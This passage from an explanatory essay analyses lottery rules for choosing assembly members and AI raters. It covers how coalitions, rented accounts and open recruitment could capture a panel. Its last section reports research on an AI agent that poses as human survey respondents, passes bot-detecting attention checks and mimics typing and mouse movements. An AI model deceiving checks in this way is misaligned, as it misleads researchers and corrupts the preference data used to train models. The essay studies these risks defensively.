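None of the nine real pools meets the theorem's condition for even one liar. The pool with the most people per feature vector has 404 volunteers and 108 different vectors, an average of 3.7 people per vector. The smallest group of people who share a vector therefore has at most three members, while the panel has 40 seats. In the pool of 239 volunteers with 202 vectors, at least one person matches nobody else, so the smallest group size, n_min, is 1. With a panel of 30, that pool would need 31 copies of every volunteer, or about 7,400 people, for the theorem to cover one liar.

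Pool richness, the condition behind the p-norm theorem, is easier to satisfy than Goldilocks's condition because only some of the groups have to be large. A p-norm rule can give members of tiny groups no chance of selection if including them would require giving someone else a high chance. Goldilocks has to give everyone a chance, so one unusual honest volunteer is enough to break its condition.

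An AI developer could recruit a far larger pool than most assemblies do, but it also needs more people with each combination of features as the number of seats rises. For example, if it wants 1,000 raters and sets quotas on five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible combinations. If all of them occur in the pool, each must have at least 1,001 people for the theorem to apply when one person lies. That requires at least 32,032 sign-ups, even if they are spread evenly across the combinations.

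### Goldilocks in nine real pools

Because the theorem doesn't apply to the nine pools, Baharav and Flanigan measured how Goldilocks performs in them. They compared its lowest selection probability with the highest minimum that any rule could achieve, and its highest probability with the lowest possible maximum. In seven pools, Goldilocks came within 10% of both limits at once, which nobody had known to be possible.

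In the other two pools, its lowest chance was about 70% of the best possible. In one of them, its highest chance was 38% above the lowest possible maximum, while Leximin's was three and a half times that maximum.

Four of the seven successes are weaker evidence than the others, because the quotas in those pools guarantee somebody a seat under any lottery rule, so every rule ties on the highest chance. Goldilocks came within 10% of both limits in three of the five pools where a rule could affect both extremes. It also stayed close to the limits when the researchers removed quotas one feature at a time, starting with the most skewed. Adjusting γ for each pool made little difference.

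Goldilocks also did better than Maximin against a lone liar who claims the most underrepresented value of every feature. Baharav and Flanigan report this test for three pools. In two of them, the liar gained far less under Goldilocks than under Maximin. In the third, where the quotas guaranteed somebody a seat, the liar's gain under Goldilocks fell once they duplicated the pool. These tests didn't include coalitions.

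### Drawing until the quotas fit

MaxEntropy, the algorithm that de Azevedo and Gölz introduce in *Maximally Random Sortition*, has no target for individual selection probabilities. It draws uniformly from all the panels that satisfy the quotas, and a simple procedure would produce the same result:

1. Draw k people from the pool by a plain lottery.
2. If they meet every quota, they are the panel.
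3. If they don't, put everyone back and draw again.

Each draw is equally likely to produce any set of k people, so discarding the invalid sets leaves all the valid ones equally likely. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a draw is, is greatest when all possible outcomes are equally likely. De Azevedo and Gölz say unpredictability hinders bribery because an outsider can't know in advance whom to approach. By contrast, the usual software for Leximin and Goldilocks chooses at random from relatively few panels, so one person's selection can be strongly correlated with another's.

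The simple procedure is far too slow to use. In the climate assembly example, with 100 seats and a pool of 1,000, a plain draw would meet the quota for unconcerned members about once in 114,000 attempts, and a typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas. MaxEntropy speeds this up by counting how many ways a partly filled panel can be completed without breaking the quotas on some of the features. It uses these counts to draw panels that already meet those quotas, then rejects any that fail the others. All valid panels remain equally likely. The method could draw a panel for 78 of 86 real selection problems.

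A uniform draw tends to give groups that are scarce in the pool close to the minimum their quotas allow, because far more of the valid panels have a makeup similar to the pool's. In the climate example, the unconcerned volunteers would average 16.2 seats, although unconcerned people make up 18% of the public. To give them 18 seats under MaxEntropy, organisers would have to narrow the quota.

### The guarantee for MaxEntropy

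De Azevedo and Gölz prove that MaxEntropy keeps both internal and external manipulability at most of order k/n. Composition manipulability is the number of seats that c liars can shift on average, and it is at most the width of the widest quota range plus a term of order ck/n. Unlike the p-norm results, these bounds hold for strict quotas. They also match the best possible rate for individual chances as the pool grows.

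The theorem assumes a version of pool richness in which some set of feature-vector groups can fill a valid panel and each group has at least κn + k members, for a fixed fraction κ. The coalition may include any fraction of the pool smaller than κ. The theorem sets no condition on n_min, so it still holds when a few volunteers have rare profiles.

The proof counts panels. With κn + k people in each large group, there are at least (κn)^k/k! valid panels. At most n^(k−1)/(k−1)! panels of any kind can include a given person. Dividing the second number by the first shows that nobody's chance exceeds

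k/(κ^k × n)

The panel size k is an exponent in the formula, so the constant grows rapidly as seats are added. In the pool with the false country graduate, the two large groups each make up a fifth of the volunteers, so κ can't exceed 0.2. Even at κ = 0.2, a ten-seat panel would need about 98 million volunteers for the bound to fall below 100%. A 30-seat panel with κ = 0.4 would need about 26 trillion.

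A calculation for that pool shows that the actual gain can be much smaller than the bound. In the second column, every honest group is about ten times larger, but there is still only one liar.

| Rule | Liar's chance, 1,000 volunteers | Liar's chance, 10,000 volunteers | Chance of each honest city non-graduate, 1,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 100% | 0.17% |
| MaxEntropy | 28% | 3.6% | 0.05% |
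| Goldilocks | 24.5% | 7.7% | 0.04% |
| ∞-norm | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.004% |

Under MaxEntropy, the liar's chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, as its theorem predicts. Under Goldilocks, it falls only with the square root of the pool's size. The Goldilocks theorem doesn't cover this pool because, before the lie, no valid panel could include the city non-graduates.

MaxEntropy also defeats the scheme with the ringleader and 100 accomplices. Only a tiny minority of valid panels include the ringleader, and MaxEntropy doesn't favour those panels to help the accomplices. The ringleader's chance would drop from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

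### How much protection real assemblies have

De Azevedo and Gölz compared selection probabilities in 47 real pools for which all the algorithms they tested finished in time. They used a smoothed version of Goldilocks that organisers have adopted. These are the results for Leximin, Goldilocks and MaxEntropy, with probabilities from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Highest chance in the pool, average | Highest chance, median | Lowest chance in the pool, average | Lowest chance, median |
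|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 0.975 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.052 |
| Goldilocks | 0.958 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| MaxEntropy | 0.909 | 1 | 0.034 | 0.008 |

A median of 1 means that under each rule, at least half the pools had someone who was certain or almost certain of a seat. Switching from Leximin to MaxEntropy reduces the average highest chance by less than seven percentage points but cuts the average lowest chance by more than half.

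The pools and quotas therefore cause much of the problem. Some pools are also very small. One in the wider collection had 57 volunteers for 36 seats, so even a plain lottery would have given each volunteer a 63% chance.

The choice of rule can still affect how many people have near-certain seats. If the quotas guarantee one person a place, the highest chance in the Goldilocks formula is always 1, so raising other people's chances to 1 does not increase the penalty. De Azevedo and Gölz found that Goldilocks tends to give several people high chances in such pools, while MaxEntropy does not.

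These figures describe the pools as organisers recorded them, so they don't measure how much a volunteer could gain by lying. A volunteer who copied the profile of someone with a guaranteed seat would usually have to split the chance of getting that seat with them. If the quotas require exactly one person with that profile, each of the two would have a 50% chance. That is still a large gain for a volunteer who would have a 5% chance if they told the truth.

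The theorems bound gains by showing that nobody's chance of selection can be high once the pool is large enough. In at least half of these pools, somebody's chance was already close to the maximum, so the argument offers no useful protection at the pools' current size. The bounds are better evidence about which rules benefit from larger pools than about whether a particular assembly is safe.

For a particular pool, organisers can instead run a simulation before the draw to see how much volunteers would raise their chances of selection by claiming to have the scarcest profiles. An AI developer could do this each time it selects raters. If people with one profile were almost certain to be selected, the developer might be able to reopen recruitment more cheaply than an assembly organiser who has to send another round of letters.

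## From one person's chance to a group's seats

A coalition that wants to influence a model needs several members on the same panel. Its average number of seats is the sum of its members' selection probabilities, even if one member's selection depends on another's.

If everyone in the pool has the same chance of selection, k/n, a coalition with a share α of the pool has αn members and gets αk seats on average. A coalition with 30% of the pool therefore gets an average of 30% of the panel even if all its members fill in the form honestly, and a lottery that made lying useless would not change that average.

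Limiting each person's chance of selection also limits how many seats a coalition can expect. If nobody's chance exceeds twice k/n, a coalition with 30% of the pool can expect at most 60% of the seats. It often gets fewer, because liars compete with one another for the same seats. Suppose the climate assembly reserves exactly 18 of its 100 seats for unconcerned people, who are 50 of the 1,000 volunteers. An honest concerned volunteer has an 8.6% chance of selection, and a lone liar could raise it to 35%. A coalition of 100 concerned volunteers can expect 8.6 seats if they all tell the truth. If every member could gain as much as the lone liar, they would expect 35 seats, but only 18 are reserved. They do best when about half of them lie, which wins them 13.6 seats on average and leaves the real unconcerned volunteers with nine seats instead of 18.

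### Equal chances can hide different risks

The coalition's average number of seats does not determine how often it wins a majority. For example, a panel of ten might be drawn from a pool of 100 people that includes a coalition of ten. A plain lottery makes every possible panel equally likely. A block lottery divides the pool into ten fixed blocks of ten people and draws one block as the panel. Both lotteries give each person a 10% chance of selection and the coalition one seat on average.

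In the plain lottery, the coalition wins at least six seats about 3 times in 100,000. In the block lottery, a coalition that fills one of the blocks takes the whole panel 1 time in 10. If we know only each person's chance of being selected, we can say only that the coalition wins at least six seats no more than one time in six, since winning six seats that often already gives it an average of one seat.

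In *No Stratification Without Representation*, Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019) analyse the variance of a group's seats, which is the average squared distance from the mean. When everyone has the same chance of selection, the variance for a group of a given size depends only on how often pairs of its members are on the panel together. For this coalition of ten, any increase in the average chance that two given members both get seats raises the variance by 90 times that increase.

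| Lottery | Average seats | Chance that two given members both sit | Variance | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.9% | 0.82 | 0.003% |
| Blocks, coalition fills one block | 1 | 10% | 9 | 10% |
| Blocks, one member in each block | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows that correlation can also work against a coalition. Benadè and colleagues proved that, among lotteries with equal chances, switching from one to another can't lower one group's variance without raising some other group's. They also proved that the plain lottery has the smallest worst-case variance. Organisers who don't know who belongs to a coalition therefore have good reason to stay as close to a plain lottery as their quotas allow.

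### Why the usual software uses few panels

Leximin and Goldilocks set goals for individual chances. To find a lottery that meets such a goal, Flanigan and colleagues use a method called column generation:

1. Start with a small collection of panels that satisfy the quotas.
2. Find the probabilities for these panels that best meet the goal.
3. Search for the valid panel that promises the greatest improvement, and add it to the collection.
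4. Repeat until the most promising panel is already in the collection, which proves that no other lottery would do better.

The collection can stay small because of Carathéodory's theorem, a result in geometry. It implies that a lottery over at most n panels can produce any achievable set of selection probabilities for n people. A pool of 1,000 people therefore needs at most 1,000 panels, which leaves almost all valid panels with no chance of being drawn.

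The method optimises only each person's chance of selection, so it doesn't control who is selected together. Many lotteries can produce the same individual chances, and de Azevedo and Gölz point out that implementation details determine which one the software returns. They warn that this can cause "extreme correlations" between people's selections. Such correlations might help or hurt a coalition, and an outsider would find them hard to arrange. But a dishonest organiser could put allies together in the same few panels without changing anyone's individual chance, so auditing those chances wouldn't reveal the manipulation.

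De Azevedo and Gölz built a second algorithm, FairMaxEntropy, for organisers who want to keep the fairness of Leximin or Goldilocks. It aims for the individual chances that either rule would give, but otherwise makes the draw as random as possible. To compare the algorithms, the researchers counted the distinct feature vectors on each panel across 39 real pools and scaled the counts. Leximin scored 0.823 with column generation and 0.910 with FairMaxEntropy, close to the 0.914 of MaxEntropy, which draws uniformly from all valid panels. Time limits stopped some FairMaxEntropy runs before the chances fully matched their targets, but the comparison suggests that column generation itself makes panels less varied.

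In another test, closer to the problem of a hidden coalition, the researchers removed the quotas on one feature, such as age, and checked how often each algorithm satisfied them anyway. For many combinations of pool and feature, column generation never did, because no panel in its collection had the right numbers. No quota covers a hidden coalition either, so a small collection of panels could also consistently give it too many or too few seats. The test didn't measure how often a coalition would win a majority.

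MaxEntropy rules out the fixed blocks in this example. De Azevedo and Gölz proved that it treats people with identical features alike, both individually and in combination, so two such people are equally likely to sit with any given third person. In the block lottery, anyone selected sits with the other nine members of their block and nobody else, even if all 100 people have the same features.

Unpredictable combinations also make it more expensive to bribe people before the draw. A briber who knew the blocks could pay six people in one of them and have a 10% chance of controlling a majority. Without quotas, MaxEntropy is the same as the plain lottery, and the briber would have to pay 37 of the 100 people for the same chance.

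Publishing the possible panels gives back some of this advantage. Organisers often release an anonymised list of panels, usually 1,000, and draw one live so that the public can check everyone's chances, as Baharav and Flanigan describe. At an assembly in Michigan, lottery machines picked the three digits of the winning panel's number. With a list of 1,000, the draw has at most 1,000 outcomes, whichever algorithm produced the panels. Coalition members who recognised their own entries could compare them to find the panels on which they were close to a majority. An AI developer that used a public list could leave less time for bribery by holding the draw soon after publication.

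### The chance of a majority in a plain draw

For a plain lottery, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a coalition's seats can rise above their average by luck. If the coalition has a share α of the pool, and α is below one half, its chance of winning at least half of the k seats is at most

exp(−2k(1/2 − α)²)

With 145 seats and α = 0.3, the bound is exp(−11.6), or about 9 in a million. The actual chance in a very large pool is lower, at about 2 in 10 million. Smaller panels are much riskier, and with 30 seats the bound rises to 9%. The bound also weakens quickly as the coalition approaches half of the pool. At α = 0.4, it is 5.5% even with 145 seats.

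A coalition may not need a majority to change what a model learns. Replacing the 1/2 in the formula with the share of seats the coalition wants gives the bound for other targets. A coalition with 30% of the pool has at most a 5.5% chance of getting 40% or more of the seats on a 145-seat panel, so that outcome is much harder to rule out than a majority.

The formula doesn't include the size of the pool, so a developer has to add seats to make a lucky majority less likely. But adding seats without enlarging the pool raises k/n, which loosens the bounds on lying. A developer that wants both protections therefore needs a large panel and a much larger pool.

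### Which quota lotteries have a comparable bound

A comparable bound holds when there is one feature and each of its values has a fixed number of seats. De Azevedo and Gölz proved that MaxEntropy is then the same as stratified sampling, which holds a separate plain lottery within each group. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the total from several plain lotteries. If the coalition expects μ seats in all, and μ is less than k/2, its chance of winning at least half the panel is at most

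exp(−2(k/2 − μ)²/k)

If half of the 100 concerned volunteers lied, they would raise the group's expected total to 13.6 of the climate assembly's 100 seats, but its chance of winning a majority would still be at most 3 in a trillion.

Stratifying can also make the number of seats a group gets more predictable. Benadè and colleagues consider stratified draws from a whole population, where everyone has the same chance and each stratum gets seats in proportion to its size. In their example, a panel of 20 is drawn from 500 women and 500 men, and 90% of the women and 10% of the men hold a certain opinion. In a plain lottery, the number of seats for people with this opinion has a standard deviation of 2.2. Drawing ten women and ten men reduces it to 1.3. If half of each sex holds the opinion, stratifying makes almost no difference.

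Their main theorem is that stratifying, with a suitable method for rounding seats, can't multiply the variance of any group's seat count by more than (n − 1)/(n − k), where n is here the size of the population. For the Irish Citizens' Assembly that factor is about 1.00003. Most of the random stratifications they tried on American survey data gave a modest improvement, worth about one extra seat on a panel of 50. A coalition with less than half of the pool needs luck to win a majority, so it benefits from high variance. It would do best to spread its members evenly across the strata, but its variance would still be about the same as in a plain lottery.

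Limiting the variance only weakly limits the chance of a majority, though. In the pool of 100, the plain lottery's variance of 0.82 shows only that the coalition of ten wins six seats at most 3.2% of the time, which is about a thousand times the true figure. The theorem also assumes that everyone has an equal chance of selection, which quotas make impossible when the pool is skewed.

Most assemblies set quotas on several overlapping features. For these, the manipulation theorem for MaxEntropy limits individual chances and average seats but not the chance of a majority. A cruder bound follows from the way MaxEntropy works, since it is equivalent to repeating a plain draw until the quotas hold. Let a be the chance that a single plain draw satisfies the quotas. Even if every panel with a coalition majority happened to satisfy them, the coalition's chance of a majority couldn't exceed

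exp(−2k(1/2 − α)²)/a

In the original climate example, where the quota allows 16 to 20 unconcerned members, *a* is about 1 in 114,000. A coalition with 10% of the pool would have at most a 1.4-in-a-billion chance of winning at least half the seats, and one with 20% would have at most a 0.17% chance. For a coalition with 30%, the calculated upper limit is above 100%, so it rules out nothing. With 20 or 30 quotas, *a* can be far smaller. Adding seats doesn't necessarily help either, because a larger plain draw from a skewed pool is less likely to satisfy the quotas. A developer would have to estimate *a* from the submitted forms, because the coalition can change it by lying.

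Leximin and Goldilocks have no such guarantee when the software uses column generation, and the block lottery shows that one can't be derived from individual chances alone. But the software lists every panel it might draw and each panel's probability, so organisers can add up the probabilities of the panels on which a suspected group has a majority. Flanigan and colleagues note that organisers can also forbid panels that include two members of the same household, and a developer might do the same with raters who share an employer. Both measures work only against groups that the organisers can identify.

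### Committees chosen by cryptographic sortition

Designers of blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain together, often have to calculate the risk of a hostile majority. Some blockchains use a lottery called cryptographic sortition to choose the participants who will propose or approve the next update. According to *Blockchain Trilemma Solver Algorand has Dilemma over Undecidable Messages* (2019), a participant's chance of selection in Algorand is proportional to their stake, the amount of the currency they hold. An attacker therefore gains nothing by splitting the same stake among a thousand accounts. Raising the attacker's α costs money because it is a share of something scarce.

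*Biscotti* (2018) applies this kind of lottery to machine learning. Many participants train a model together, and committees chosen by a stake-weighted lottery check and combine their contributions. An attacker with a committee majority could accept poisoned updates to the model. If each seat is treated as an independent draw, 26 members are enough to keep an attacker with 30% of the stake below a 1% chance of a majority. *Biscotti* uses the 1% threshold for tests that lasted 100 rounds. If each round had a new committee and a 1% risk, the attacker would have a 63% chance of winning a majority at least once. A developer that draws new raters for every batch of data would therefore need a much stricter limit for each draw. With a limit of 9 in a million per draw, the total risk over 100 draws would be below 0.1%.

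A larger panel is more likely to reproduce the pool's majority, so adding seats helps only while the attacker is in the minority. *Accord* (2026), a design for settling disputes on the Solana blockchain, gives the odds for panels of jurors drawn by stake. An attacker with 40% of the stake wins a majority on a 3-seat panel in 35% of draws and on a 31-seat panel in 13%. With 60% of the stake, those figures rise to 65% for the 3-seat panel and 87% for the 31-seat panel.

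Some blockchain rules limit an attacker's seats in every draw. *Deterministic Bounds in Committee Selection* (2024) shows that if a rule never multiplies an attacker's share of the initial weight by more than 1/λ, an attacker with at most λ/2 of the weight can't get more than half of the voting power. With λ = 0.6, for example, an attacker with 30% of the weight could never get more than half of the voting power.

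One rule in that paper, Stitch, gives each participant a stretch of a line in proportion to their weight, then picks whoever is at evenly spaced points from a random start. With 100 equal participants and ten seats, it picks every tenth person. If the order is fixed, Stitch is a block lottery with only ten possible committees. A coalition in ten neighbouring places always gets exactly one seat, while a coalition in every tenth place gets either the whole committee or nothing. The paper includes an optional step that shuffles the participants first, which in this example makes Stitch a plain lottery.

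Timing gives blockchains another defence against bribery. In Algorand, participants can't predict whether the lottery will select them. In *Blockene* (2020), a blockchain that runs on mobile devices, attackers must choose whom to corrupt before they can learn which honest participants will be on the committee. But raters may work for weeks after the draw, which gives a briber time to find them. MaxEntropy can't prevent this, though a developer could make raters harder to find by keeping their names secret.

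A pool of raters also has no natural equivalent of stake. If a developer made each person's chance of selection proportional to a cash deposit, a coalition would have to pay for its share, but so would everyone else, and the panel would represent wealth instead of the public. Giving each person one entry avoids that problem, but it lets a coalition increase α by persuading more of its supporters to sign up.

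## How recruitment fills the pool

How much a coalition can raise its share of the pool depends on who can enter. Assembly organisers usually invite people at random, so a coalition can't choose which of its supporters are invited. Companies that supply raters to AI developers mostly advertise the work and let people apply.

### Invitations from a population list

If organisers invite a uniform random sample of the population, as Baharav and Flanigan assume, the average number of volunteers from any group is

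letters sent × the group's share of the population × the group's acceptance rate

Sending twice as many letters doubles the number of people from each group in the pool without changing the mix, so Flanigan and colleagues expect large pools to satisfy pool richness. They note that chance can still skew the numbers in very small groups.

Random invitation also limits how much of the pool an enthusiastic movement can fill. Suppose 50,000 of a country's 50 million adults, or 0.1%, belong to a movement. If organisers send 20,000 letters, about 20 will go to members. Even if all 20 accept, while only 5% of other people do, members will make up 2% of a pool of about 1,020. The other 49,980 members can't enter, though an open call would have admitted them all.

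The limit is weaker when few other people accept. Typically, only 2% to 5% of the people organisers contact are willing to take part. If 2% accepted, the same 20 members would make up almost 5% of a pool of about 420. They would make up only 1% of the pool if 10% accepted. Persuading more ordinary people to accept, for example with better pay, therefore also protects the pool against a movement.

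Random invitation needs a good list of residents. Gölz, Maly and colleagues (2026), in *City Sampling for Citizens’ Assemblies*, explain that inviting people at random is easy in the Nordic countries, which have central population registers. Organisers in the UK and the US use postal lists, which are incomplete and underrepresent rural areas, Hispanic households and households that don't speak English, among others. Germany has a separate register in each of its 10,755 municipalities, and organisers have to ask each one for access. The organisers of a German assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to people in at most 80 municipalities while giving every resident of the country the same chance of an invitation. Gölz and colleagues designed algorithms that can meet all these conditions.

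Letters can cluster even when everyone has an equal chance of invitation. In a simplified national version of the German problem, a town of 2,500 people should receive an average of 0.6 letters. A lottery could meet that average by sending the town 250 letters about 0.24% of the time and none otherwise. If everyone in the town belonged to one movement and all those invited accepted, compared with 5% of those invited elsewhere, the movement would make up a fifth of the pool whenever the town received letters. Its members would receive the same number of invitations on average as if they lived all over the country, but the number would vary much more from one lottery to the next.

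### How raters sign up in 2026

In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a rater who uses the pseudonym Katya describes a typical route into the work. After AI had automated much of her work in content marketing, she clicked on a LinkedIn post from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles. The post led to Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, where an AI interviewer named Melvin asked her to turn on her camera. She thought it was a scam and closed the page. Some weeks later, she received a message inviting her to apply to Mercor, and this time she did the interview. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.

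On her first project, Katya joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client" and cancelled the project within days. Mercor then offered her work judging a chatbot's conversations, including how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and she had 45 minutes between signing the contract and joining an introductory call.

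Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Mercor's competitor Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and now earns money from AI training, a business in which companies hire lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. The journalists Arends and Cleary collected thousands of job postings from Mindrift, part of the data company Toloka, and found that the postings promised no work. Recruits wait in what the company calls a "talent pool", according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

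Who enters the pool depends on who sees an advertisement, needs the money and has time to apply. Nobody draws a random sample first, so the formula for invitations doesn't apply. A movement could post the link in its own channels and help supporters prepare for the interview. Referrals could bring in supporters even faster. If one member referred two others, and each newcomer did the same, the group would have 1,023 members after nine rounds.

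Joining a vendor's workforce doesn't guarantee work on a particular model. If a vendor fills projects with whoever replies first, a coalition whose members watch for offers can take more than its share of places. A lottery among everyone available would remove that advantage. Keeping the client's name secret, as Mercor did, makes it harder for a coalition to target one developer. But a coalition that wanted to promote the same opinion everywhere wouldn't need to know whose model its members were training.

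### Winning seats without lying

The theorems on manipulation don't cover a coalition that adds people who answer truthfully. Suppose a group has s people in the pool and exactly q seats on the panel. If m coalition members join the group, and the lottery treats everyone in it alike, they can expect

q × m/(s + m)

of its seats. In the climate panel with two seats for four less concerned people, sixteen entrants who really are less concerned can expect 2 × 16/20 = 1.6 seats. The original four now have a 10% chance each, instead of 50%.

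Sixteen people who lied about which group they belonged to would win the same 1.6 seats, and composition manipulability would measure what they had taken from the less concerned. But all three measures of manipulability are zero for the honest entrants, because nobody has misreported anything. The panel still has two less concerned members, as the organisers intended. But if the entrants all work for the same oil company, its employees now hold most of the seats meant for everyone who is less concerned.

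The first few entrants add the most expected seats. If four join a group that already has four people, they can expect to win one of its two seats between them. The next twelve add only 0.6 expected seats. However many join, they can't win more than two seats, so quotas limit how many seats a coalition can win when its members all have the same features.

A coalition with more varied supporters can avoid this limit. If seven of its sixteen entrants were less concerned about the climate and nine were more concerned, it could expect 1.96 seats instead of 1.6. To expect half of the ten seats, it would need 87 entrants, thirteen of them less concerned, compared with 100 entrants in a plain lottery. The quota makes the coalition's task slightly easier in this case.

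With several quotas, a single honest entrant can be very powerful. A movement could persuade a real country graduate to volunteer as the only one in the pool of 1,000, instead of having someone falsely claim to be one. Leximin would guarantee either person a seat. Goldilocks and MaxEntropy would give them a much lower chance, but neither rule can stop a coalition from gaining seats by making up more of the pool.

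### When a larger pool makes capture easier

A larger pool tightens the bounds on lying, but whether it also protects against a movement depends on who joins. Suppose a developer uses a plain lottery to draw 1,000 raters from a pool of 10,000 people, including 100 members of a movement, and then doubles the pool.

| Pool | Members of the movement | Each person's chance | Movement's expected seats |
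|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 20,000 after more random invitations | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 20,000 after an open call in which half the newcomers are members | 5,100 | 5% | 255 |

Both ways of doubling the pool halve each person's chance of being selected, but the open call gives the movement 25 times as many seats. Enlarging the pool increases the movement's share whenever its members make up a larger fraction of the newcomers than of the existing pool.

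The usual warning signs may weaken as the coalition enters. Before the sixteen entrants join the climate pool, a more concerned person can raise their chance of selection by 32 percentage points by lying. Afterwards, that person would compete with 20 others for the two reserved seats, and the gain would fall to about one point. Flanigan and colleagues' measure of self-selection bias would fall from 4.2 to 0.2, because the pool would have almost the right mix of attitudes. An organiser who reopened recruitment to fix the skewed pool might conclude that it had worked, although the coalition could expect 80% of the reserved seats.

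Organisers therefore need to look at how the scarce groups grew as well as how large they are. Sixteen sign-ups over several weeks from different places are less suspicious than sixteen in one afternoon from the same link. Neither pattern is proof, since a local newspaper article could bring in many honest volunteers at once.

### One video and 30,000 sign-ups

In July 2021, Sarah Frank, a teenager, posted a TikTok video recommending Prolific, a site where researchers pay people to complete surveys, as a way to earn extra money. She had no connection with the company. The 56-second video had 4.1 million views within a month, according to MyJoyOnline. Charalambides (2021), writing on Prolific's behalf in *We recently went viral on TikTok*, reported that about 30,000 people signed up as a result, most of them women in their twenties.

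The newcomers soon changed who was answering surveys. Prolific's co-founder, Phelim Bradley, told reporters that women had given about half of the responses on the platform before the video, but gave as many as 75% for a few days afterward. Their share then fell to about 60%, Futurism reports. In one study with 300 participants, 91% were women. Bradley estimated that the video had disrupted about 4,600 studies, a third of those active at the time, though researchers could save most of them, according to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021).

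These percentages give a rough idea of the newcomers' share of responses. If the regular participants were still half women and all the newcomers were women, newcomers gave half of all responses at the peak. If some of the newcomers were men, the newcomers' share was even higher. When the figure had fallen to 60%, newcomers were still giving at least a fifth of the responses.

Prolific had not balanced its samples by sex or age unless researchers asked it to. Quotas for sex and age would have prevented most of the visible damage. Suppose a pool of 10,000 people includes 1,000 women under 30, and another 9,000 women under 30 then join. In a plain lottery for 100 seats, the newcomers would win about 47 on average. If a quota gave women under 30 exactly ten seats, the newcomers would win nine on average.

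But those nine seats would otherwise have gone to the young women already in the pool. People who follow the same TikTok creator may have more in common than their age and sex, and a quota can't correct for traits that nobody records. If a video attracted 9,000 people who matched the whole pool in age and sex, quotas on those features wouldn't reduce the newcomers' 47 seats.

Prolific offered to refund its fees for studies in which fewer than a quarter of participants were male, and temporarily made its representative samples free. It also let researchers exclude people who had joined after the video. This filter works even when researchers don't know what trait the newcomers share, but it also excludes honest newcomers. Charalambides warned that it could also leave researchers with more experienced participants, who may be less naive about how studies work. A coalition could avoid the filter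 by joining months before it meant to act.

Frank's followers came for the money and had no shared instructions about how to answer, so this was not an attempt at capture. But their arrival shows how quickly an open pool can change. A political movement with an audience of the same size could probably bring in thousands of people too, and the pay would give them another reason to join.

### One person with many accounts

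So far, we have assumed that each entry in the pool belongs to a different person. If one person controls 40 of the 1,000 accounts in a pool, a plain lottery for 100 seats gives that person an average of four seats and about a 99% chance of at least one. An honest volunteer with one account has a 10% chance of a seat. Cryptographic sortition prevents this advantage by weighting selection by stake, but a lottery that gives each account one entry has no equivalent safeguard.

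People trade raters' accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups that offer accounts on Prolific, CrowdGen and Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI. Workers in countries where the platforms pay little, or have stopped operating, want accounts from richer countries because the wages are higher. They connect through a residential proxy, which makes them appear to be using a home internet connection in the account's country.

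AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as a Spanish resident and met a man with a Kenyan phone number who claimed to obtain ten working accounts a day. He began opening an Outlier account with their phone number, but they stopped when the platform asked for photo ID. They also tried to buy an account for $70. The seller twice demanded more money and never delivered the account, so advertised prices are poor evidence of what a working account costs. When the reporters offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work, one man replied that a Canadian account owner was already paying him 50%. Another wanted work for his team because Outlier had blocked his 40 accounts.

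Briefly's *AI training is booming* summarises a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. These counts show that a market exists, but they don't measure the proportion of raters who use it. Blocked accounts are also evidence that platforms catch some traders.

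Rented accounts can undermine quotas because the person doing the rating may not match the owner's profile. The owner may be a 60-year-old woman in rural Spain, with documents to prove it, while a young man in Nairobi does the rating. The lottery would count her features even though the developer received his judgements. A coalition could rent accounts from people in the scarcest groups without forging any profiles. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors accounts for fraud.

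The traders the reporters met wanted wages. Nothing in the investigation suggests they were trying to influence a model, and people who want to keep their jobs have a reason to rate as the client asks. But a group that did want influence could rent accounts from the same sellers.

### Accounts run by AI

Keeping 40 accounts active used to take the labour of 40 people, but AI can now do that work. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, describes an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. It uses a prompt of about 500 words to answer as a particular person, with an age, sex, race, education, income and home state. It remembers its earlier answers, imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and makes plausible typing errors.

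Westwood's agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent always typed 17. It also matched its answers to the education of the person it was playing, identifying 30% of US state capitals as someone who had not finished high school and 95.5% as someone with a postgraduate degree. Westwood used OpenAI's o4-mini, and much stronger models have come out since.

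For his tests, Westwood used census figures to draw the agent's demographic traits at random. An attacker could instead give every agent the traits scarcest in the pool. Survey payments could also cover the cost of running the agents. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that each response cost about five cents to generate, while a person typically earns $1.50 for one. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Those polls were close, so the numbers can't be applied directly to preference data, but a reward model trained on closely divided ratings could be similarly sensitive.

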